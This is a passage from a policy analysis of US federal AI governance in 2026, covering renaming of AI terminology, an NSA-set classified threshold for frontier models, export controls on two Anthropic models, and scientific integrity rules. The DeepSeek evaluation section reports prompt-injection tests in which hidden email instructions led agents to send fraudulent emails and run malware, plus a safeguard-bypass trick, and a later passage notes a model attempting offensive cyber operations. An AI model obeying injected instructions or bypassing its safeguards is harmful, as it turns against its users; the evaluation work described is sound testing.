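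One of these revisions did come from the president's staff. In 2026, OMB, which is part of the Executive Office of the President, updated its circular on risk management in federal agencies, and NIST changed SP 800-221 to match. OMB's circular is public and NIST named it as a reason for the revision, so readers can compare the two documents and comment on the result. The order on vocabulary gave readers no such opportunity, and NIST's bulletin does not mention the new term among its updates.

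In the workshop report, NIST also applied the new vocabulary to an event that took place before the order. NIST held its workshop on AI incidents in May, four months before Trump proposed the new name. In November, it published the participants' views as a report on "SI Incident Management", with a contact email address that begins with "si". The report covers the same subject as the workshop, and NIST still traces the work to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. But someone who reads only the title might think the participants had met to plan for machines more intelligent than people.

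These changes were fast because replacing a term takes no scientific judgment, so a web editor can do it. Changing a test result would require an official to get scientists to alter or suppress their data, and the scientists might refuse or tell a journalist. Raising or lowering a limit on acceptable risk would require someone to choose a new limit. NIST's quick compliance with an order about words is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an order to change a test result or a risk limit. It does show that a president can change the vocabulary of NIST's new publications within weeks, without a comment period or any finding that the old term was wrong.

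### Where "artificial intelligence" survives

NIST's renamed topic page still has the older term in its links, such as "AI Risk Management Framework" and "Trustworthy AI". The 2023 framework can probably keep its name as a historical document. A revised framework would be a new document, so the order would seem to require the new term, perhaps even in the title. State laws that name the framework by its present title would then not match the title of the new version. A court would probably treat the new version as the same framework, but lawyers could dispute that.

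Congress doesn't have to follow the order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discusses a draft House bill called the SAFE AI Act, while the White House calls its own task force the SI Force. In early December Representative Ted Lieu guaranteed that from next year Congress would not use "SI" for AI in general, except for a frontier language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it. If Lieu is right, Congress and the White House could use the same abbreviation for very different sets of systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government does.

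Federal agencies that follow the order still mix "super intelligence" and "AI". Giella found that officials had mostly complied, but that a State Department page described an international agreement as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance super intelligence in science, and half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. Readers can work out what these pages mean, but mixed terms are a bigger problem in technical guidance, where a reader may reasonably assume that two terms refer to different things.

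### A term that already had a meaning

"Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, often in nearly every field. Walker noted on the day of the UN speech that it was unclear whether Trump meant the term in this sense. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the new usage more aspirational than accurate.

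The White House argues in the order that today's frontier systems do far more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. The *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds, according to Stanciuc, that the old name implies mere copying of human thought. This is a reasonable argument for renaming the most advanced models, but it doesn't justify giving a spam filter the same name, which the order also does.

In the order, the term is two capitalized words, while the technology industry usually writes it as one. The two forms sound the same, and writers don't always distinguish them in print. For example, the summary at the top of Dickey's article for privacy professionals gives the federal term as "superintelligence".

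The new term could mislead developers about which models to test for misuse. A company that sees NIST's draft practices for evaluating "SI-driven uplift" might assume they apply only to future systems that outperform every human expert, and so not test its current model. But a model that isn't superhuman can still help a novice grow a dangerous virus by supplying knowledge the novice lacks.

The opposite mistake could affect laws and company promises. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence. If a bill used the word without defining it, and a court borrowed the executive branch's definition, the ban would cover software that recommends films. A court would probably avoid that absurd result, but Congress would do better to write its own definition. Similarly, a developer might promise to notify the government before it trains a "superintelligent" model. The promise might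 not apply for years under the usual meaning, but under the order's definition it would apply to every AI model the company trains.

NIST can avoid this problem by writing capability thresholds that describe what a model does. "The model doubles the share of novices who complete this laboratory procedure" means the same thing whichever term NIST uses, and testers can check it. A threshold that applied to any model "approaching super intelligence" would be hard to interpret even if everyone agreed on the term.

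The abbreviation "SI" also poses a difficulty for NIST, whose measurement work already uses it for the International System of Units, the modern metric system. The context will usually make the meaning clear, but anyone searching NIST's publications for "SI standards" may now find documents about both metric units and super intelligence.

### What companies can do about the two vocabularies

Many organizations cite NIST's terms in their policies, contracts and supplier questionnaires. Dickey, an attorney who works on data privacy and AI, advises them not to treat the change in terminology as a question of whether to change every reference to AI. The two terms may cover the same systems in one setting and different systems in another, so organizations have to keep track of both.

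Suppose a hospital's contract requires a software supplier to follow NIST's guidance on "AI systems". The order doesn't require the hospital to amend the contract. But if NIST later publishes guidance on "SI systems", the supplier might claim that the contract doesn't cover the new guidance. The hospital could prevent this by adding a sentence saying that "AI" includes any system that federal agencies call SI under the definition in section 9401(3).

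Replacing "AI" with "SI" throughout the contract would be riskier. State laws and the hospital's other contracts would still use "AI", Congress might define "SI" differently, and a later president could revoke the order. The hospital should also cite each NIST document by number, version and date, because the title may change.

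## The 2026 order giving the frontier model threshold to the National Security Agency

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a capability threshold for advanced AI models and left the decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). NIST had declined to set such thresholds in NIST AI 800-1. The new threshold covers only hacking ability and is based on a classified test, and the order names no role for NIST in setting it. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a separate legal power to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models.

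### What section 3 says

Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gave three officials 60 days to act: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of Defense (acting through the NSA's director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks). They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce (acting through NIST's director).

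Clause (a) requires the three to build a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets that threshold in consultation with the National Cyber Director (who advises the president on cybersecurity), the science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency and others in the Defense Department. NIST is not on that list. The other officials must consult it about section 3 as a whole, but the NSA's director can choose the threshold without consulting it.

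The clause is unclear about whether the director only sets the general threshold or also decides whether each model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as giving the director both jobs.

Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as covered;
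- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as ending with the public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

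Clause (c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

Section 3 doesn't specify what should happen if the government's tests produce an alarming result. The NSA's threshold determines which models officials ask to examine, not which are too dangerous to release. If a developer handed over a covered model and officials found that it could break into hospital networks without human help, the developer could still release it under section 3 alone when the 30 days ran out. NIST AI 800-1 at least advised developers to consider a delay in such a case.

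### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The order came after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April. Anthropic at first gave it only to a limited group of organizations, which used it to look for security flaws. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed agreements in early May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so its testing center seemed well placed to lead the government's work on dangerous models.

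Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on May 4 that the National Cyber Director's office at the White House had already been discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models that governments use. In June the White House told NIST's center to pause its public reports on model tests, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, which relied on the *Wall Street Journal*.

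That same month Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards for public use. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the bureau acted on reports that users could override Fable's safeguards and use it to create cyber threats. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check the nationality of all its users, so it shut off access worldwide.

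The bureau later let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners, whose names remain undisclosed. It lifted the controls entirely on June 30, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), and the models returned on July 1.

Export controls restrict sending sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners. The government had never before enforced them against an AI model already in use. It is unclear whether they apply when a foreigner uses a model over the internet, because the foreigner receives the model's answers while the model stays on the company's computers. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes a Lawfare article in which the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent rules for using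 it.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

On June 26 OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

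Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fuller argument, while Conner's October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), focuses on what the public still doesn't know about the system. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but says the executive branch now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner argues that after June 12 every developer knew what could happen to a company that displeased the government, so a request to delay a release carried an implicit threat.

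People with very different politics agree that the order is compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favors technological progress, described it as an involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

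The administration can point to clause (c), but that clause covers only "this section" and doesn't restrict the Commerce Department's export powers, which come from other laws. A developer can therefore decline to join the voluntary framework and still receive an export control directive on the day it releases its model.

Conner's description fits what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July. It is harder to tell whether it fits later releases, because there is no public record of the government refusing one or of a developer releasing a model against its wishes. The system lacks features that make ordinary licensing tolerable, such as published criteria, a decision deadline and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of licensing because the government acted arbitrarily and after the fact.

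Transformer also suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of its models. In a separate dispute, a federal judge ruled in August that the government's attempts to ban the company were unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). That ruling makes the suspicion reasonable but doesn't show why Commerce acted on June 12. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit its release, so a grudge against Anthropic can't fully explain the government's actions. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

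### A framework that the public can't read

The officials met their deadline of August 1. Two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On August 4 the White House went through the framework with selected companies and told them it would not be published. It was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

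Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source system with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the government's review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

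If the leaks are accurate, the framework departs from the order in two ways. Its term "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, while the order mentions only cyber capabilities. It also excludes open models, which the order does not. That exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the next day that the administration was considering adding open models.

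Axios reported on September 9 that the companies involved had seen and marked up a draft of the framework but were now relying largely on memory, so they may not have a copy. It also reported that the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before the model is released.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then refused to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November. The refusal came in a letter of October 30 with an index of what the government had withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index,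 which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31.
- A draft of the executive order, dated May 24, includes a discussion of legal authority. The government cited it as the record that answered Protect Democracy's question about the framework's legal basis, and withheld it as privileged.
- The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. They run from June 25 to September 17.

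The dates of those messages support Conner's argument. Officials began clearing partners the day before OpenAI's limited preview, five weeks before the framework was final.

The government's reasons for withholding the framework have also changed. In August a White House official defended the secrecy, saying that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information. Either the framework contained classified material all along, or someone classified it later. Protect Democracy had argued that the order calls for classifying only the benchmark.

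### The NSA's threshold and NIST's drafts

| | NIST AI 800-1 | NSA threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | NIST published both drafts in full | Benchmark classified, framework unpublished |
| Expertise | Measurement specialists, with comments from more than 70 outside experts | Specialists in codes and hacking; outside advice unknown |
| Scope | Chemical, biological, cyber and other misuse | Cyber capabilities, according to the order |
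| Who sets the threshold | Each developer | The NSA's director |
| How to contest it | Written comments, but no appeal | No public comments and no known appeal |
| Legal effect | None directly | None directly, though the government has used export controls separately |

The order corrects one serious weakness in NIST's drafts, which let developers set their own thresholds despite a conflict of interest. Under the order, a government official sets a single threshold, which removes that conflict at least for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The NSA is also probably better qualified than NIST to judge whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, because breaking into computer systems is part of its work.

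That expertise is less useful for other dangers. A model might give a novice excellent help with growing a virus but write poor attack code. It would fall below a threshold based on cyber capabilities, although NIST AI 800-1 covers biological misuse in detail. The leaked wording about national security risks might cover such a model, but applying it would require a biological benchmark, which the order doesn't call for.

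NIST offered no appeal either, but readers could publicly explain what was wrong with a weak recommendation and compare the two drafts. If the NSA's director raised the threshold so that a favored company's model no longer qualified, outsiders would have no text to compare. A developer could dispute its own designation privately, but the order's terms create no rights enforceable against the government in court.

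The NSA's threshold is therefore easier to change for political reasons than NIST's guidance, and such a change would be harder to detect. The officials needed only 60 days to write the framework, without a public comment period. Outsiders have another reason to want evidence instead of assurances, because the NSA previously had a part in a NIST standard that was compromised.

### The case for secrecy, and the objections

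There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models on the answers, by accident or on purpose, and the scores would no longer mean much. Some tasks might also rely on flaws that the software's maker hasn't fixed. A test of whether a model can shut down a particular type of power station controller would help someone planning to do it. The choice of tasks might also show hostile governments which attacks the NSA fears most.

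The list of trusted partners may also be sensitive. The government says the list comes from customer lists companies submitted in confidence. Hackers who wanted an unreleased model could use it to choose targets.

These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The rules for submitting a model, the criteria for choosing partners and the legal authority for the program would be of little help to an attacker. Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying that the framework is still evolving, but NIST published its own drafts while they were evolving so that people could suggest changes.

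Whether the threshold should be secret is harder to decide. The NSA could describe it in general terms, for instance as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the test tasks secret. A developer could then predict whether its next model would qualify. A hostile government would learn roughly what the NSA considers dangerous, but it could probably guess that already.

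Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objects mainly to the NSA both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it, because without an outside check nobody with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency.

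The proposal would let experts look for technical errors without publishing the test. It would protect less against political pressure, because the research centers depend on government contracts, many from the department that contains the NSA. Published criteria for partners would probably protect more against that pressure, since a rejected company could compare itself with the criteria and complain to Congress or the press.

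Without such criteria, an administration could favor its friends. Conner imagines one that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence of anything like this, but the current secrecy would make it hard to discover. A more immediate problem is that smaller AI companies can't prepare for rules they haven't seen, while large competitors have discussed those rules with the White House. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for the framework to be published. Companies that don't know what the review involves may also decline to volunteer for it, which would leave gaps in the government's knowledge.

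Others think the order asks too little of developers. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, argues that the order built much of what a workable system needs but should have made participation mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for hackers.

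### What Congress could change

Congress could assign the threshold to NIST by statute. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would have NIST and other agencies publish hazard levels for AI models. The agencies would still need to keep some test material secret, and NIST's director would still answer to the president. But developers and the public could see the published levels and any changes an administration made to them.

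The House bill from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, which has cleared the Science Committee, and the Senate Commerce Committee's text would protect NIST's testing center from abolition by establishing it in law. The NSA's director would still control the threshold unless Congress also took it away.

Several other measures deal with testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would set up transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. Conner describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address the government's power to restrict models. None of these appears to have become law by early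 December.

Conner would let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. The president could veto that override, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without presenting its own measure to the president. Court review would probably protect a developer better, provided that Congress wrote a standard for the judge to apply.

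Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. They could attach conditions to spending bills, which a president is more reluctant to veto. They could also hold hearings on the June directive and subpoena the framework without the president's approval. The administration might claim executive privilege, and a court fight could last months. Committees could still question the officials who consulted NIST, and ask NIST's director what advice the agency gave and whether the NSA took it.

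## Scientific integrity rules, tested by the 2019 hurricane forecast dispute

A NIST scientist who believes that an official has distorted or suppressed a test result can complain under a scientific integrity policy. Such policies typically require agencies to report findings accurately, forbid officials to suppress them for political reasons, and provide a way to investigate complaints. They leave policy choices to officials. If NIST's scientists found that a model doubled novices' success at growing a virus, an official could still decide that the model's benefits outweighed the danger, but would not be allowed to report that the model made no difference.

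The best-known test of these rules took place at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Weather Service and, like NIST, is part of the Department of Commerce.

### An unsigned statement about Hurricane Dorian

On September 1, 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, President Trump wrote on Twitter that Alabama was among the states that would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". About 20 minutes later, the Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, told the public that the storm would not affect the state. The forecasters were answering worried callers and didn't know about the president's message. Their forecast proved right. Three days later, Trump displayed an official map on which someone had used a black marker to extend the storm's possible path into Alabama.

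In an unsigned statement on September 6, NOAA said that some of its forecasts between August 28 and September 2 had shown that tropical-storm-force winds could reach Alabama, and it criticized the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms". The first point was true, although the chance was small and applied to only part of the state. NOAA used real forecast data, which it had not altered, to defend a misleading claim and discredit correct advice.

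Several people complained, including Craig McLean, NOAA's acting chief scientist. NOAA had a code of conduct for its scientists, another for their supervisors, and a procedure for investigating violations. It asked the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit chartered by Congress, to assemble an outside panel.

In findings released in June 2020, the panel concluded that Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting administrator, and Julie Kay Roberts, its communications director at the time of the statement, had violated the policy. It found that the statement was not based on science and that senior Commerce Department officials had largely driven it. Stephen Volz, a career NOAA executive, accepted the findings for the agency. The department's inspector general separately criticized the department for leading a flawed process that gave the Weather Service too little say. The inspector general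 also traced the pressure for a statement to the White House.

Neither Jacobs nor Roberts was punished. NOAA's policy covered people at NOAA, so the panel had no power over the department officials above them.

McLean lost his post as acting chief scientist later in 2020. According to AlterNet's *Trump fires NOAA's chief scientist* (2020), which relied on the *New York Times*, McLean had asked new political appointees to acknowledge the scientific integrity policy. One of them, Erik Noble, told McLean the next day that he had already been replaced.

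In 2025 Trump nominated Jacobs to lead NOAA again. At his hearing that July, Jacobs told senators he would not approve an inaccurate statement under political pressure, and the Senate confirmed him in October. Between the hearing and the vote, NOAA put Volz and Jeff Dillen, a lawyer who had led the agency's investigation, on leave. NOAA said the reasons were unrelated, and there is no public proof of retaliation. But a NOAA employee considering a complaint could see that the official found in violation had been promoted and that two people who handled the case had been put on leave.

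### The rules from 2021 to 2025

A week after taking office in January 2021, President Biden issued a memorandum ordering a review of scientific integrity policies across the government. The review led to a model policy in January 2023, which described protection from inappropriate influence as one of the hallmarks of scientific integrity.

NIST has had a scientific integrity program since 2011. *Scientific Integrity* (2019) applied to employees and associates "engaged in scientific activities". *Scientific Integrity Program* (2024) explicitly added political appointees. This closed a possible gap, because under the 2019 wording an appointee who rewrote a press release about an experiment might have claimed not to be engaged in scientific activities.

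The Department of Commerce adopted a stronger policy for all its agencies on January 15, 2025. The department promised that officials would not suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes. Biden left office five days later, so his administration had too little time to put the policy into practice.

On May 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14303, published as the Federal Register's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). He told agencies to follow nine principles, under which science should be:

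- reproducible;
- transparent;
- open about error and uncertainty;
- collaborative and interdisciplinary;
- skeptical of its own findings and assumptions;
- designed so that evidence could prove a hypothesis false;
- subject to unbiased peer review;
- accepting of negative results;
- free of conflicts of interest.

Until agencies wrote new policies, they had to go back to the ones in force on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term. For NIST, that would mean the 2019 policy, which doesn't mention political appointees. NOAA restored its earlier policy within two weeks, but it isn't clear whether NIST formally did the same. In the Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025), published that August, NIST said its research was already built on similar principles and that it planned to update its directives, training and staff surveys. The department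 had paused its January policy, objecting to the requirements on diversity and on appointing integrity officers in each bureau.

Two other parts of the executive order bear on catastrophic risk. Under one, agencies may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where the scenarios are otherwise pertinent to the agency's action. An AI-assisted pandemic may be very unlikely in any given year, but it is clearly pertinent to guidance on preventing one, so the exception should cover NIST's work. An official who disliked that work could still call its assumptions overly precautionary.

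Trump also told agencies to review everything they had done between January 2021 and January 2025, including guidance documents and scientific evaluations, and bring it into line with the order. That covers the AI RMF and NIST AI 800-1. NIST's chapter of the Commerce plan doesn't mention reviewing either.

### Arguments over the 2025 order

The White House cited some good examples of agencies presenting caution as science. In one, the National Marine Fisheries Service, which is part of NOAA, used a worst-case projection of the right whale population that it thought was "very likely" wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the resulting opinion, which had threatened Maine's lobster fishery. Trump also criticized agencies for using a climate scenario that assumed implausibly high coal use.

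Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the order for confronting the "reproducibility crisis", in which many published results fail to hold up when other scientists repeat the work (CEI's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*). Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation told the American Institute of Physics (AIP) that scientific cultures resist change and that the order offers a path to change. The nine principles are hard to dispute, and the Miami Herald compared them to a list that any scientist would endorse.

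Trump justified the order by citing a five-year fall in public confidence in scientists, but in *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025), FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, pointed to survey evidence that confidence had begun to recover. Gehrke and Pacenza argue in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression* (2026) that agencies have cited the order's standard to justify removing scientific information from public view. In *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (2026), Jules Barbati-Dajches, an analyst writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues more broadly that the order has weakened protections for scientists across the government.

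The strongest evidence for that charge is the section on enforcement. A senior appointee, usually someone the president chose, must direct the process for judging violations, and that process is the "sole and exclusive means" of addressing them unless the law requires otherwise. The appointee "may" consult officials with scientific expertise but doesn't have to. In the Dorian case, an outside panel investigated and a career executive accepted its findings. If the 2025 order had applied then, an appointee of the administration whose statement was in question would have directed the process.

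The order protects employees from attempts to stop them considering alternative scientific opinions. But nobody can enforce it in court, and it applies to national security work only as far as the agency head chooses.

### Who judges a complaint now

On August 19, 2026, Commerce replaced its paused policy with the Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026). For parts of the department without their own procedures, a complaint now goes through four steps:

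1. The department's scientific integrity officer, whom the Secretary designates and who reports to the Deputy Secretary, has 14 days to decide whether to investigate.
2. If the officer goes ahead, he or she appoints five department employees: a senior chair, a lawyer and three experts on the subject. At least one expert should come from outside the unit where the complaint arose.
3. The committee has 120 days to investigate and 30 more to report. A majority must agree on its findings.
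4. The officer has seven days to make the final decision and recommend any discipline.

NIST has its own procedures, so it investigates complaints about its own staff and reports confidentially to the department's officer twice a year. NIST also forbids retaliation against people who report research misconduct. But its procedures must comply with Trump's 2025 order, which puts a senior appointee in charge. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, meets the order's definition of a senior appointee. If he were designated, he would oversee complaints about the testing center, which he also runs as acting head.

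NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* compared the new policy with the January 2025 version. The department had deleted the promise that officials would not suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes, and a reference to protection from inappropriate influence. The department did not answer NPR's request for comment. Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, told NPR that the change "eliminates the guardrails against political interference".

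The new policy still bans making up or omitting data, and it requires honesty, objectivity and transparency when people communicate about science. A scientist could argue that suppressing a report for political reasons isn't transparent, but would have to persuade officials who answer to the Secretary, without the explicit rule that would have settled the question.

The new policy improves on the 2019 rules in one respect. It covers political appointees throughout the department, and complaints about people who work directly for the Secretary or Deputy Secretary go to the inspector general. It would therefore apply to officials like those who drove the Dorian statement, though not to White House staff.

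### The DeepSeek evaluation

On September 30, 2025, NIST's testing center, then called CAISI, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

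The security tests produced larger differences. In one, testers hid malicious instructions in material, such as an email, that an AI agent would read while working for its user. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran malware. In another test, testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, and the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

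Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The scientific integrity rules treat his statements differently from the measurements.

| Part of the evaluation | What it is | Could a complaint reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of hijacking and of compliance with malicious requests | Measurement | Yes, if someone invented, changed or omitted results |
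| DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Measurement that depends on which claims count as misleading | The counting, yes; the choice of claims, probably only if it was dishonest |
| "American AI dominates" | Summary of the results | Possibly, if it misrepresented them |
| Relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" | Policy opinion | No |
| Testing Chinese models for propaganda | White House instruction | No |

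Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, accused NIST of demonizing DeepSeek. He said that the evaluation had found no back door or spyware, and that people can run the models on their own computers without sending data to China. Both points are correct, but they don't rebut the hijacking results, because a model with no hidden code can still follow instructions in an attacker's email.

A better objection is that CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights itself, while customers use closed American models through company services that may add their own filters. The comparison is useful to a company choosing between the two products, which would want to know how they perform as sold, but it is weaker evidence of whether DeepSeek trained its models carelessly. CAISI doesn't appear to have replied to Hartford. His objections would make a poor integrity complaint in any case, since the rules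 exclude honest differences of opinion.

The Dorian case suggests that the "dominates" line is the most exposed part of the evaluation. NOAA's leaders broke the rules by misrepresenting sound data. In the center's evaluation, however, American models did lead on most measures, so Lutnick's wording was boastful but not clearly false.

### Whether the White House censored the center in 2026

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, published in *Tech Policy Press* in June, Hickok (2026) wrote that the work of NIST and CAISI "is now being censored". The claim rests on a June 9 *Wall Street Journal* report that the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its model assessments. The *Journal* relied on several unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid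 national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Gizmodo named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI could keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

Most later accounts repeat the *Journal*'s report, so they add little independent confirmation. But people who would normally support the administration took the report seriously. On June 26 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office).

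The instruction followed other interventions. In April the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed the removal partly to hostility toward his former employer, Anthropic. In May Commerce took down a web page about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Despite the halt, NIST has since posted three assessments, none of an American model. Two cover GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The third, a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

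Even the reports on Chinese models have reportedly narrowed. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited a report that the center no longer publishes results on propaganda and censorship. The White House had asked for those evaluations in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Khanna asked for an explanation by September 1, but no reply appears to be public.

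"Censored" is therefore a fair word if it means that officials reportedly stopped a government center from publishing. No source shows that they changed a finding or buried a particular report because it was embarrassing. Some critics ABC News quoted in November feared that the White House might later alter or mute the center's findings. Others thought closer ties to the White House could bring the center more prominence and money.

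A scientist at the center would struggle to challenge the halt. Cairncross works in the White House, so the Commerce policy doesn't cover him. Lutnick could treat the halt as a national security matter, which would let him decide whether Trump's 2025 order applied. If he applied it, the scientist would have a reasonable argument, because the order tells agencies to publish scientific information that will substantially affect important private decisions. A hospital deciding which model to trust with patient records is making such a decision. But the order makes an exception for policies that protect national security.

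### Why a threshold is only partly protected

A capability threshold combines a scientific finding with a judgment about how much danger is acceptable, and integrity rules protect only the finding. Trump's 2025 order excludes "non-scientific aspects" of decisions, and earlier integrity policies also left such judgments to officials. Officials can therefore influence how a threshold works without falsifying anything.

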